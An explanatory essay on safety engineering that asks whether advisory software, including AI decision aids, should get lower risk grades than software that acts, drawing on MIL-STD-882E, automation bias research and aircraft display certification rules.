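# Advisory AI and automation bias: should software that only advises be rated as lower risk?

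## Why software that advises is graded below software that acts

Advisory software gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision, or the action, to that person. Commanding software produces output that takes effect without anyone deciding on it. The same program can be either, depending on where its output goes. For example, a bug in a hospital program that calculates insulin pump rates might shift the decimal point, turning 2 units an hour into 20. If the program sends the rate straight to the pump, the patient gets 20 units an hour. If it shows the rate on a bedside screen, a nurse reads it first. A nurse who knows the patient may well see that 20 is absurd and call the pharmacy, but if the ward is busy and the program has been right every day this year, she may enter 20.

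In defence, aviation, medicine and European law, regulators tend to ask less of software that advises than of software that acts, because they expect the person using it to catch its errors. Here, "advisory discount" means that reduction in requirements, and "operator" means the person using the software, such as a pilot, doctor, judge or programmer. If operators tend to enter whatever the screen shows, the discount is a mistake.

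The difference in grading is easiest to see in a table from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call by its number, MIL-STD-882E. The standard sets out how the Department's programmes and contractors must find hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment, grade them, and document the remaining risk. Its software rules are among the minimum requirements for a contractor whenever a contract calls for the standard. Smith (2012), in a conference overview titled *MIL-STD-882E*, traced these rules to a joint software safety handbook that the Pentagon published in 2010 and a 2008 NATO guide on munitions software.

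### Rigour instead of failure rates

For most hazards, the Department grades risk by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. For a valve, an engineer can estimate the likelihood by testing a few hundred on a rig or checking the previous model's record, then place it on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable" (roughly, less than one in a million).

The likelihood of a software failure is hard to estimate because bugs do not develop through wear, as faults in a bearing do. The decimal-point error produces a wrong dose every time the triggering input occurs and never otherwise, and nobody knows beforehand how often that will be. Engineers write most such programs for one system, so there is usually no failure record to consult. The Department says that working out the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical ...", so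 it drops likelihood and asks how much control the software has over the hazard.

The grade determines how thoroughly developers must look for errors. The required level of rigour is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that gives enough confidence that a safety function will perform as required. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) also describes the purpose as confidence in the software. The grade sets the minimum work needed to assess risk and does not forecast failure; the Department of Defense warns that its grading matrix "is not an assessment of risk". The reasoning is roughly that the less there is between a software error and the harm, the surer developers must be that the software contains no such error. The grade therefore depends heavily on what counts as being between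 the error and the harm.

### Five degrees of control

The Department sorts software functions into five control categories. In plain words:

1. Autonomous. The software controls hardware that can cause harm, and nobody and nothing else can detect an error and step in before the harm.
2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to catch the error. This category also takes in software that displays information on which the operator must immediately carry out a predetermined action, where a fault or a delay in the software lets the accident happen.
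3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues commands that a "control entity" (a term the Department leaves undefined) must complete, and the system has redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. This category also takes in software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, again with several independent safeguards.
4. Influential. The software generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident.
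5. No safety impact. The software controls nothing that matters for safety and supplies no information that does.

The display clause in category 2 and the information clause in category 3 show that the scale doesn't simply rank software that controls hardware above software that displays information. Suppose a program monitors the pressure in a fuel tank and, when the pressure climbs too high, tells the operator to open a relief valve within a minute. The program moves no hardware, but the tank will burst if it fails to give the warning. It therefore belongs in category 2, along with software that works the valve directly but has an independent cut-off as a backup.

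If the operator also has several separate pressure gauges and a mechanical valve that opens without anyone's help, the same program can move down to category 3 because of the extra hardware. For that category, the Department asks for "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms" and gives no credit for an experienced or sceptical operator.

Influential software has no such condition. The scope of the label "safety-related" is debatable, because the Department elsewhere reserves the term for marginal and negligible harm, yet also grades influential software for catastrophic harm.

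### What each grade demands

The Department then combines the control category with the severity of the worst credible outcome in a table. Catastrophic means possible death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm causes someone to miss at least one working day, and negligible harm causes no missed working days. Each cell gives a software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding grade.

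| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the work, and also the risk level that goes on record if the developers leave the work undone.

| Index | What developers must analyse | What they must test | Risk on record if they skip it |
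|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Not a safety matter |

Hospitals follow other rules, but the insulin program can illustrate the difference. An overdose can kill, so the outcome is rated catastrophic. If a cable connects the program to the pump and nothing can stop the pump, the program gets index 1, and someone has to analyse the code, which contains the misplaced decimal point. If the program shows the dose on a screen instead and is rated influential, it gets index 3. The developers then have to analyse the requirements and architecture and test in depth, but they don't have to analyse the code. Their tests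 may or may not include the input that triggers the bug.

The size of the reduction depends on the severity of the harm. Between autonomous and influential software, it is two steps for catastrophic harm, three for critical harm, one for marginal harm and none for negligible harm. For critical harm, index 1 becomes index 4, which removes all the required analysis and leaves only safety-specific testing. Some displays get no reduction. The tank-pressure program in category 2 has index 1 if a burst could kill, as it would if it were autonomous.

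The grade also affects who must agree when a programme skips required work. The programme manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal acceptance of the risk. For autonomous software that could kill, the missing work counts as a high risk, and a representative of the system's users must concur before anyone accepts it. For influential software that could kill, it counts as a medium risk, and the Department does not require that concurrence. The lower grade therefore removes users' formal say over skipped checks, even though it relies more on them to catch the software's errors.

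The scheme has spread beyond weapons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, includes the same five categories in its guidance to applicants, *Computing System Safety* (2020), alongside a set from NASA. The guidance defines criticality as severity combined with degree of control, and the FAA accepts other methods if applicants can justify them. The FAA does give some weight to displays, though. Its list of software that applicants should treat as a safety item includes software that displays safety data, and its examples of software errors include an incorrect or unclear message that leads an operator to a wrong decision.

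### Where the standard stands now

The 2012 tables are still current. The Department issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023, and Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes the changes. The main purpose was to add harm to civilians to the standard's foreword, definitions and list of requirements to identify. The other changes were routine, and none was to a software table. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the active version.

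The Air Force's Materiel Command drafted a revision F in January 2021, according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk in which Green spoke for himself and not for the Department. The cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" because software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which returns the same output for the same input. The drafters included AI in the software assurance process and planned a separate criticality matrix and index for it, but had finished neither.

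Progress since then has been slow. The Department chartered a joint working group in September 2021, and the group first looked for an outside standard that could replace 882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people together. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical members had found 62 gaps in 882E. If the group recommended keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council agreed, the Air Force would publish revision F in increments and then turn to a revision G.

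There is no sign that 882F has come out. On 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued safety rules for one of its test centres, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, that still use 882E with Change 1. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, an official overview of the field, cites AI and autonomous systems as reasons to develop the field further, but the field's central standard has no guidance on AI yet.

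For an AI model that recommends a course of action (Green's example output is "engage or not to engage"), this leaves engineers with the 2012 categories, which at least apply to any software. The work assigned to each index suits such a model less well, because a learned model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, and reading its code line by line reveals little about what it will recommend.

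### When the operator does not catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself. The nurse shows it when she enters 20 without doing the sum she would once have done on paper. Laboratory experiments established the effect, and researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that come from it. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down the left engine because the display indicates a fault there, although the other instruments point to the right-hand one. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a shadow on an X-ray that the software left unmarked.

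People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. For example, a radar operator who has sat through forty false alarms in a week might silence the forty-first, which is real. Telling operators to distrust the screen may therefore reduce errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, but do as much harm by leading them to reject good advice.

An engineer who assigns a control category has to consider authority, time and independent safeguards, but not how often operators accept a wrong display. Green listed operators trusting an AI system too much, or ignoring it, among the system's failure modes, but did not suggest how either should change the grade.

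Elsewhere in the same standard, the Department trusts people much less. It ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from best to worst: designing it out, reducing it through design changes, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards with critical or catastrophic outcomes, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. Telling the nurse to check the number on the screen is a procedure, so it would rank last as a remedy for a known hazard, yet her presence can lower the rigour required of the software by two grades. This can be defended on the grounds that the ranking concerns measures that designers add against a hazard, while the control category describes how much power the software has in the finished system. But the procedure and the lower grade both depend on a person doing the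 right thing in time.

The Arnold rules go further and limit how much credit analysts can give to human action. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a human action is a main safeguard, analysts may not rate the accident as less likely than level C, which is "occasional" on the 2012 scale. The rule is sensible, but the Air Force cites no study for the range, which covers human error in general. Noticing a machine's rare error may well be harder than remembering to close a valve.

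Advisory software deserves a lower grade only if its operator is an independent check, using information other than the advice and not failing for the same reason. She needs another source of information, time to consult it, and enough knowledge to see when it disagrees with the advice. She also has to keep consulting it after months in which the advice was fine. We can measure how close real operators come to this by the follow rate on wrong advice, f, which is the share of wrong recommendations that operators act on. In a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to work out how separate failures combine into an accident, f multiplies the rate of wrong advice. If f is near 1, advisory software is hardly safer than software that acts directly and should have the same grade. If f is one in a thousand, the lower grade looks reasonable. The Department's tables assign the lower grade regardless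 of f.

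## The assumption about the human check, worked through with numbers

In a fault tree, gates join the failures that could lead to an accident. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above it. Under an AND gate, all the failures must happen to cause that event, and if the failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities.

When the insulin program drives the pump directly, the fault tree has one branch, in which the program gets the dose wrong. When the program only displays the dose, an AND gate joins two branches, because the program must show a wrong dose and the nurse must enter it. If the program is wrong once in 10,000 doses and the nurse lets through one wrong dose in 1,000, an overdose happens once in ten million doses. At that rate, it seems reasonable to spend less on checking the code.

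The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities ask analysts for evidence of "sufficient AND-Gate protection", such as design redundancy, against a failure spreading to the top of the fault tree. An engineer can test a redundant valve on a rig, but it is harder to estimate the probability that the nurse will miss an error.

### One engineer's figures

Smith (2018), an engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tries to put numbers on the control categories in a conference talk, *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*. He sets the probability of software failure to 1, following a Pentagon handbook that requires this when no analysis supports a lower figure. He gives each hardware safeguard a failure probability of 0.0001 and the operator an error probability of 0.001. Because the software is certain to fail, the probability at the top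 of the fault tree depends only on the safeguards, and Smith uses it to determine the control category.

| What stands between the software failure and the accident | Probability of the accident | Category in Smith's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 Autonomous |
| An operator who must carry out a set action | 0.001 | 2 Semi-autonomous |
| Two hardware safeguards | 1 in 100 million | 2 or 3 |
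| Three hardware safeguards | 1 in a trillion | 3 Redundant fault tolerant |

Smith tried the method on a fictitious launching system, where the accident was an inadvertent launch. The probability was about one in a million, which he rated as category 2. He calls his ranges a "rule of thumb", and the values behind them are one practitioner's illustrations. No study of operators supports the 0.001. That figure is at the optimistic end of the Air Force's range for human error at its Arnold test centre.

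The 0.001 also covers only one kind of mistake. Smith's operator knows which predetermined action to take but forgets, fumbles or is too slow. A nurse who enters a wrong dose from the screen does what she meant to do, and does it on time. Her mistake is believing the number, which nothing prompted her to doubt. There is no reason to expect these two mistakes to be equally common.

Another weakness of Smith's tree for the display case is the AND gate between "the software fails to display the information" and "the operator fails to act". If the display is the operator's only cue, she can't act on information she never received. The Department of Defense says of such displays that a software fault or delay will allow the accident or fail to prevent it, which describes an OR gate. With an OR gate and software failure set to 1, the accident also has a probability of 1. Smith's 0.001 applies only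 if the operator has another cue to open the valve, such as a separate pressure gauge.

Even if the AND gate stands, the result depends heavily on the operator's error rate. If she errs three times in ten, the probability of an accident is 0.3. In Smith's scheme, a probability between 0.001 and 1 needs further study to decide between categories 1 and 2. A display that relies on her alone is therefore far from qualifying for category 3.

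### How much the check is worth

Suppose software gives wrong advice with probability q, and operators act on wrong advice with probability f, the follow rate. Then wrong actions caused by the advice occur at this rate:

wrong actions = q × f

Software that acts without a human check causes harm at rate q. If it only advises a person, the rate is q × f, where f is the probability that the person follows the advice when it is wrong. That reduction is the most that a lower risk rating for advisory software can reflect. The formula is exact under this definition of f, but approximate if an analyst substitutes some other human error rate.

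Take 10,000 recommendations from software that is wrong 1% of the time, so that 100 of them are wrong.

| Follow rate on wrong advice (f) | Wrong actions | Improvement on commanding software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.3 times |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1.25 times |

A scale with numerical grades helps in judging whether an improvement of that size should change a rating. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and each allows a tenth of the dangerous failures that the level below it allows. For a safety function that a plant rarely calls on, level 1 allows between one failure in ten calls and one in a hundred, and level 2 between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. On that scale, an operator with f = 0.1 adds one full level, one with f = 0.3 adds about half a level, and one with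 f = 0.8 adds about a tenth of a level, while only Smith's f = 0.001 would add three levels.

The Department of Defense attaches no probabilities to its criticality index, so there is no official conversion between the two scales. If each step of the index stood for a factor of ten, the two-step reduction for software that could kill, when it is influential rather than autonomous, would require f = 0.01. The reduction for critical harm is three steps, which would require f = 0.001. Operators could then let through no more than one wrong recommendation in a thousand, and the Department doesn't ask programmes to show that they meet this limit.

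One complication in using q × f to guide a rating is that f may depend on q. If developers halve the error rate q from 2% to 1%, and operators who now see fewer mistakes go from following 30% of wrong advice to following 60%, the rate of wrong actions stays at 0.6% and the improved software is no safer. Whether operators relax that much has to be measured, but an analyst who measures f on an early version can't assume that it will hold for a later one.

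The other complication is that operators also reject correct advice. Call the probability of this u. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right action, and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, the total becomes:

all wrong actions = q × f + (1 − q) × u

Advisory software does less harm than commanding software only if u is less than q × (1 − f) / (1 − q). With q at 1% and f at 0.3, the limit is about 0.007, so an operator who overrides more than seven correct recommendations in a thousand does more harm than she prevents. The limit shrinks as the software improves, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override. Having a person check a very accurate system could therefore make things worse. This supports letting some software act by itself, with the rigour that commanding software requires, but it does not support a lower risk grade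 for the advisory version.

### When the operator shares the failure

Multiplying the nurse's ordinary error rate by the software's error rate assumes that a wrong display leaves her as likely to get the dose right as she would be otherwise. That assumption is often false. For example, an air defence operator may see only the tracks that the software puts on his screen. If the software drops an aircraft, he also loses his means of detecting the error, so his follow rate for that error is 1, however alert he is.

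*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses this kind of case, in which an operator fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. It argues that calling this "over-reliance" can mislead, because the label suggests remedies, such as training or procedures, that may not address all the causes. Training would do little for the air defence operator, who needs a second radar.

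A little algebra shows how quickly shared failures take over. Let c be the share of the software's errors that the operator has no means of seeing, and let g be her follow rate on the rest. Then:

f = c + (1 − c) × g

If c is 0.2 and g is 0.1, f is 0.28. Even if an extraordinary training programme cut g to 0.001, f would fall only to about 0.2, because she still could not see one error in five. The designers could lower f further by giving her another source of information.

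Adding a second person helps less than it appears to, for the same reason. If one approver lets through 30% of wrong advice, two independent approvers would let through 9%. But if both look at the same screen and 20% of the errors don't show on it, the pair lets through about 21%. Nuclear risk analysts face a similar problem when they calculate the chance that a crew will get every action in a sequence wrong. Some won't use a result below a set minimum, because their methods may miss what the errors have in common.

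None of this means that the discount is always wrong. It is sound where the operator really can catch the error:

- Slow decisions. A structural engineer who gets a beam size from design software may have weeks before anyone orders the steel. She can redo the calculation from the loads, and a colleague can check hers.
- A second source. A ship's officer following a recommended course has a depth sounder, which measures the water under the hull and doesn't depend on the route planner's map.
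- Errors visible on their face. A nurse will query an instruction to give 400 tablets, and a lorry driver will not follow a route across a lake.

Even so, time and instruments help only if people use them, and operators notice absurd answers much more easily than slightly wrong ones. The nurse may catch 20 units an hour in place of 2 but miss 2.6, which could still harm a frail patient overnight. An engineer who claims the discount because errors are obvious has to ask which of the software's errors an operator would notice.

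The Department recognises some of these conditions in its notes on category 3, where it assumes redundant sources of safety information and safeguards that can respond in time. Entropic Thoughts' *Military Standard on Software Control Levels*, a short blog post, paraphrases the category as software that is not in direct control, with time to check its suggestions by independent methods. That is a sensible condition for a lower risk rating, but it is looser than the Department's, which requires more than an operator with time to spare.

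### Whether "influential" covers dangerous advice at all

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that software whose advice could kill can be in category 4, which some engineers deny. In the Department's wording, influential software, which is category 4, generates safety-related information for the operator's decisions "but does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". Smith concludes that a failure of this software causes no accident, and that the harm at stake is only ever marginal or negligible, since that is how the Department defines "safety-related". He therefore draws no fault tree for category 4, because there is no accident to put at the top.

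Navy engineers reached a similar view in Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They treat category 3 as the least critical category available for software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard.

On this reading, much of the advice that people call influential belongs in category 2 or 3, and the engineers who apply the standard are at fault, not the standard itself. The insulin display could not be category 4. It would be category 3, with index 2, if the hospital had several independent safeguards against a wrong dose. It would be category 2, with index 1, if the nurse had to act immediately on what the screen showed, and someone would then have to analyse the code.

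The Department's matrix counts against this reading, because it assigns index 3 to influential software (category 4) with catastrophic severity. If no such software can exist, there was no need to grade it. A defender of Smith could reply that the matrix also has a catastrophic cell for category 5, software that by definition has no safety impact, so perhaps the drafters just filled in the grid. But category 5 gets the same index in every column, while category 4 gets a stricter one for catastrophic harm, with its own list of analyses, so the drafters seem to have expected some software to fall in that cell.

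The wording also has a gap that Smith overlooks. Part of the definition of category 4 is that the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident. The fuel tank warning doesn't meet this condition, since the tank bursts if she does nothing. But a program that recommends the wrong target does meet it, because people die only if the operator acts on the recommendation. So does the program in the overdose case, because the overdose happens when the nurse enters the number. "No accident if the software fails" is a fair summary for information that the operator can safely miss, but not for advice that does harm when she follows it.

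Other definitions are ambiguous too. The Department of Defense calls a function safety-critical if its failure "will directly result" in a catastrophic or critical accident, but calls an item safety-critical if it could contribute to one. An engineer can therefore argue for a lower grade because a person always comes between the advice and any harm, or for a higher grade because the advice contributes to the harm.

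Some advice fits none of the categories well. Suppose a program makes a recommendation that could kill someone if it is wrong, but that calls for no immediate action, and one person checks it. The lack of urgency rules out category 2, and one person is not enough for category 3. Smith reads category 4 as being for minor harm. A cautious engineer would choose category 2 and do the work for index 1, while a less cautious one would choose category 4 and do the work for index 3. The Department allows its components to approve tailored matrices, so a programme could cover such cases for its own systems, but under the standard text the engineer has to decide.

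### The incentive to add a person

That judgement is under pressure when the software is a trained model. The code analysis for index 1 includes testing that shows each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards argue that nobody can do this for a machine-learning function, and that testing every input is infeasible even for small ones. In their view, full index 1 work on such a function would "likely be impossible". Until better methods exist, they say, the most effective way to gain confidence is to make the function less safety-significant by reducing either the severity of the harm or the software's control over it.

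Their work was funded by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy office that certifies weapons as safe. They developed their recommendations on a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and an image-recognition network identifies the recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. They advise engineers to ask whether the function needs machine learning. If it does, engineers should document whether the design can include a human in the loop or conventional hardware and software as a check. If the design can't include such a check, they should record the model's weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether outsiders will review it. One of their closing questions is whether a human operator can be "inserted into the loop to reduce the SCC" (software control category).

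There is a good case for lowering the risk grade when a person checks the robot's decisions. Someone who sees its camera picture and can stop a delivery to a stranger makes the system safer, and safety engineers are supposed to reduce hazards through design. But the grade changes as soon as the person is added, whether or not she catches any mistakes.

A companion paper, Nagy and Miller's *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), is more explicit. It calls code checks impractical for machine-learning functions, so reducing the criticality of those functions "remains paramount". If designers change a function to involve a human, its criticality rating drops and "no code check is required". This is more lenient than the Department's text, under which involving a person is not enough to put software in category 3.

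In their method, interdependence analysis, the analyst breaks a mission into tasks and judges for each one whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. In the delivery example, the operator can use her screen to take manual control, verify the recipient by eye, cancel a delivery or abort the operation. For the image-recognition step, Nagy and Miller credit a human who checks the recipient's identity "as seen by the robot". She uses her own eyes, so her check is independent of the network's judgement, but it still depends on the robot's camera. Glare or a bad angle that makes a stranger look like the recipient may fool both her and the network.

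Nagy and Miller list operators trusting the system too much as one of its failure modes, and say that final approval is "meaningless" unless the user has grounds for confidence in how the algorithm handles real conditions. They expect proper training to deal with errors that operators introduce, but Alberdi and colleagues argue that training misses some of the causes, which would make it a weaker safeguard. Although Nagy and Miller recognize the risk of overtrust, their method has no step for measuring how often the operator would approve a wrong delivery.

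That number matters in their example of a poor algorithm, which is right 90% of the time when telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. If it acts alone, ten in a hundred of its identifications are wrong. If an operator checks them and approves 30% of the wrong ones, three errors get through. If the operator approves 80%, eight get through. The control category would be the same in both cases.

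Programmes also have a financial reason to add the operator. Smith recommends considering extra hardware controls, operator verification or other design features to reduce software autonomy, and notes that a less critical category may save money on expensive tasks such as code analysis. An approval button is likely to be the cheapest of these features. Suppose a programme could build a commanding version with full rigour and an error rate of q₁, or an advisory version with less rigour and an error rate of q₂. The advisory version causes fewer wrong actions only if f, the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow, is less than q₁ / q₂, a ratio nobody can reliably estimate. If the skipped work doubles the error rate, operators must follow fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, and if it raises the rate tenfold, fewer than a tenth.

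For a trained model, the trade looks better at first. If reading the code reveals little, skipping it makes little difference, so q₂ is close to q₁, and even a mediocre operator is a gain as long as she doesn't reject too much good advice. But the lower grade also excuses the programme from the design analysis and removes the pressure to invent tests that would work on a model. Nagy and Miller suggest that certifiers may need to follow up with users during a system's first years in service. That would be a good time to measure f, but the programme would already have benefited from the lighter requirements.

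## How aircraft certification grades wrong information on a display

When regulators certify an airliner, they grade a cockpit display by what could happen if the crew believes wrong information on it. Suppose the captain's screen shows the wings level while the aircraft is banking left. The display software doesn't control the aircraft, and the captain can look at other instruments, but certification engineers consider the case where the captain trusts the screen, keeps turning and rolls the aircraft onto its side. Because that could kill everyone on board, software that only displays information can need as much checking as software that controls the aircraft.

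### Classes of failure

Engineers grade failure conditions, which are the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as "both altimeters read 500 feet too high". The condition is the same whether the fault lies in a sensor, a cable or a program. The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), define the grades in their guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, AC 25.1309 and AMC 25.1309.

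| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly less margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly more work or less margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 ("remote") | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million ("extremely remote") | B |
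| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion ("extremely improbable") | A |

A condition is also hazardous if it leaves the crew so overloaded or distressed that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately. The classes therefore include a judgement about how people will perform, which the Pentagon's control categories leave out.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance among them.

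These probabilities apply to parts that fail at random. For software, the regulators, like the Pentagon, set a development assurance level for the developers' work. The level depends on the class of the worst failure condition the software could cause. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Someone independent must verify 30 of the objectives at level A and 18 at level B. Only level A requires testing that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself.

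Designers can sometimes lower the level of one component if an independent component guards against its errors. Leaving the last step to a pilot doesn't lower the level unless the pilot's ability to cope makes the failure condition less severe.

### A blank screen and a wrong one

The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014) gives example grades for electronic flight displays, drawn from earlier certification programmes. These grades are a starting point, and the FAA still has to agree with each manufacturer's classification. EASA's AMC 25-11 covers the same subject and describes an accepted way to show that a large aeroplane's displays comply with the agency's rules.

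A display can lose data or show wrong data. The FAA separates wrong data that the system flags or the crew can easily detect from wrong data that is hard or impossible to detect and that the crew has "assumed to be correct". It calls the second kind misleading. In effect, the FAA sets the follow rate f to 1 for misleading data.

Each pilot has a primary display, and the cockpit also has a standby instrument. The FAA grades the main combinations like this:

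| Data | Both primary displays lost | Both primary displays misleading | One primary misleading and the standby failed | Every display lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll) | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Airspeed | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic if the stall or overspeed warning is also lost | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Altitude | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
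| Heading | Major, if an independent compass remains | Major to hazardous | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |

For attitude and altitude, certification treats both pilots' screens going blank as less serious than both showing the same wrong value. Under the numerical targets, designers must make the undetected error 100 to 10,000 times rarer than the blank screens. A pilot whose screen goes blank knows something is wrong and turns to the standby instrument. If both pilots see the same plausible but wrong altitude, nothing prompts them to check the standby, even though it may be working.

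For airspeed, the FAA's example of a catastrophic failure is two wrong displays combined with the loss of the stall or overspeed warning, since a working warning gives the crew another way to discover the error. Losing every heading display, including the backup compass, is worse than having wrong headings on both pilots' screens, because the crew can still check wrong headings against the compass. The FAA also accepts less strict targets if the crew has correct information about the aircraft's track over the ground.

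For engine displays, the grade changes with the crew's role. Losing required readings for more than one engine is graded hazardous, and showing misleading ones is graded catastrophic. These grades apply when an automatic controller keeps the engines within safe limits. If the crew has to do that from the readings, losing them is catastrophic too. The FAA also tells engineers to consider whether a display could lead the crew to shut down a healthy engine after a different one fails.

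The display of crew procedures, such as an electronic checklist, is the closest match to software that recommends an action. The FAA grades misleading procedures from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. Checklist software could therefore need anything from level C to level A, even though a pilot reads each item and carries it out by hand. By contrast, a defence engineer could put similar advice in the influential category and leave the code unanalysed.

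Display designers often protect crews from wrong data by removing it. When a system detects an error, the FAA wants it to take the value off the screen or put an X through it. A processor other than the one that produced the value should do this, because otherwise a faulty processor would be checking its own output. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022), a page on an aviation safety site, describes similar measures for new aircraft, such as alerting the crew when attitude, airspeed or altitude data conflict and removing invalid or misleading values. A display built this way goes blank more often, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the crew has another instrument.

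Even software that arranges the windows on a screen has to meet the level of the most critical information in any window. If one window shows level A data, the window manager needs level A because it could cover the data or put it in the wrong place.

### Hazardously misleading information

Satellite navigation has an even more precise version of this rule. A receiver guiding an aircraft towards a runway in cloud can give the wrong position because of a faulty satellite, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere or a poor arrangement of satellites. Engineers call the position hazardously misleading information when its error exceeds a set distance, the alert limit, and the crew is not warned within a set period, the time to alert. The integrity risk is the highest acceptable probability of such an event.

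The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, sets the figures in Annex 10 to its founding convention:

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km | None | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
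| Approach with vertical guidance, basic type | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The limits tighten as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends nearly 4 metres a second, so it drops about 23 metres in six seconds. A warning that takes five minutes is acceptable in cruise, but on approach the aircraft would have landed or crashed before it arrived.

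A receiver can't check its position against the true one, so it estimates how wrong it could be from the positions of the satellites and the expected errors in their signals. That estimate, the protection level, is a distance that the real error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the receiver withdraws the guidance, and the crew uses another procedure or breaks off the approach. The dangerous case is when the receiver calculates a protection level of 20 metres but the real error is 60 metres.

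Annex 10 also limits how often the guidance may disappear without warning during an approach, to 8 in a million for any 15 seconds. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, so the limit is about 80 in a million per approach, which is 400 times the limit for wrong guidance that reaches the cockpit without a warning (the integrity risk). The integrity figure does not depend on an alert pilot catching the error. It is roughly q in the earlier arithmetic and leaves out f.

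### When the crew's attention counts

The system safety guidance for certification lets an analyst assume that the crew will correct a failure if they get a recognisable indication of it and can act in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. Once the analyst has shown that the task is reasonable, they can treat correct action as certain in the calculation, because the regulators don't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. The follow rate is therefore either 1, for data that the crew cannot tell is wrong, or 0, for a failure that they can reasonably detect and handle.

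For displays, the FAA asks engineers to consider what alert the crew gets and how soon, the phase of flight, how long the failure lasts and whether the pilots would feel the aircraft moving. If the safety case depends on crew action, the crew must have information they can use to detect the failure and start correcting it. The engineers must also show that whatever protects the crew still works when the failure happens. They may need laboratory, simulator or flight tests to confirm the severity grade.

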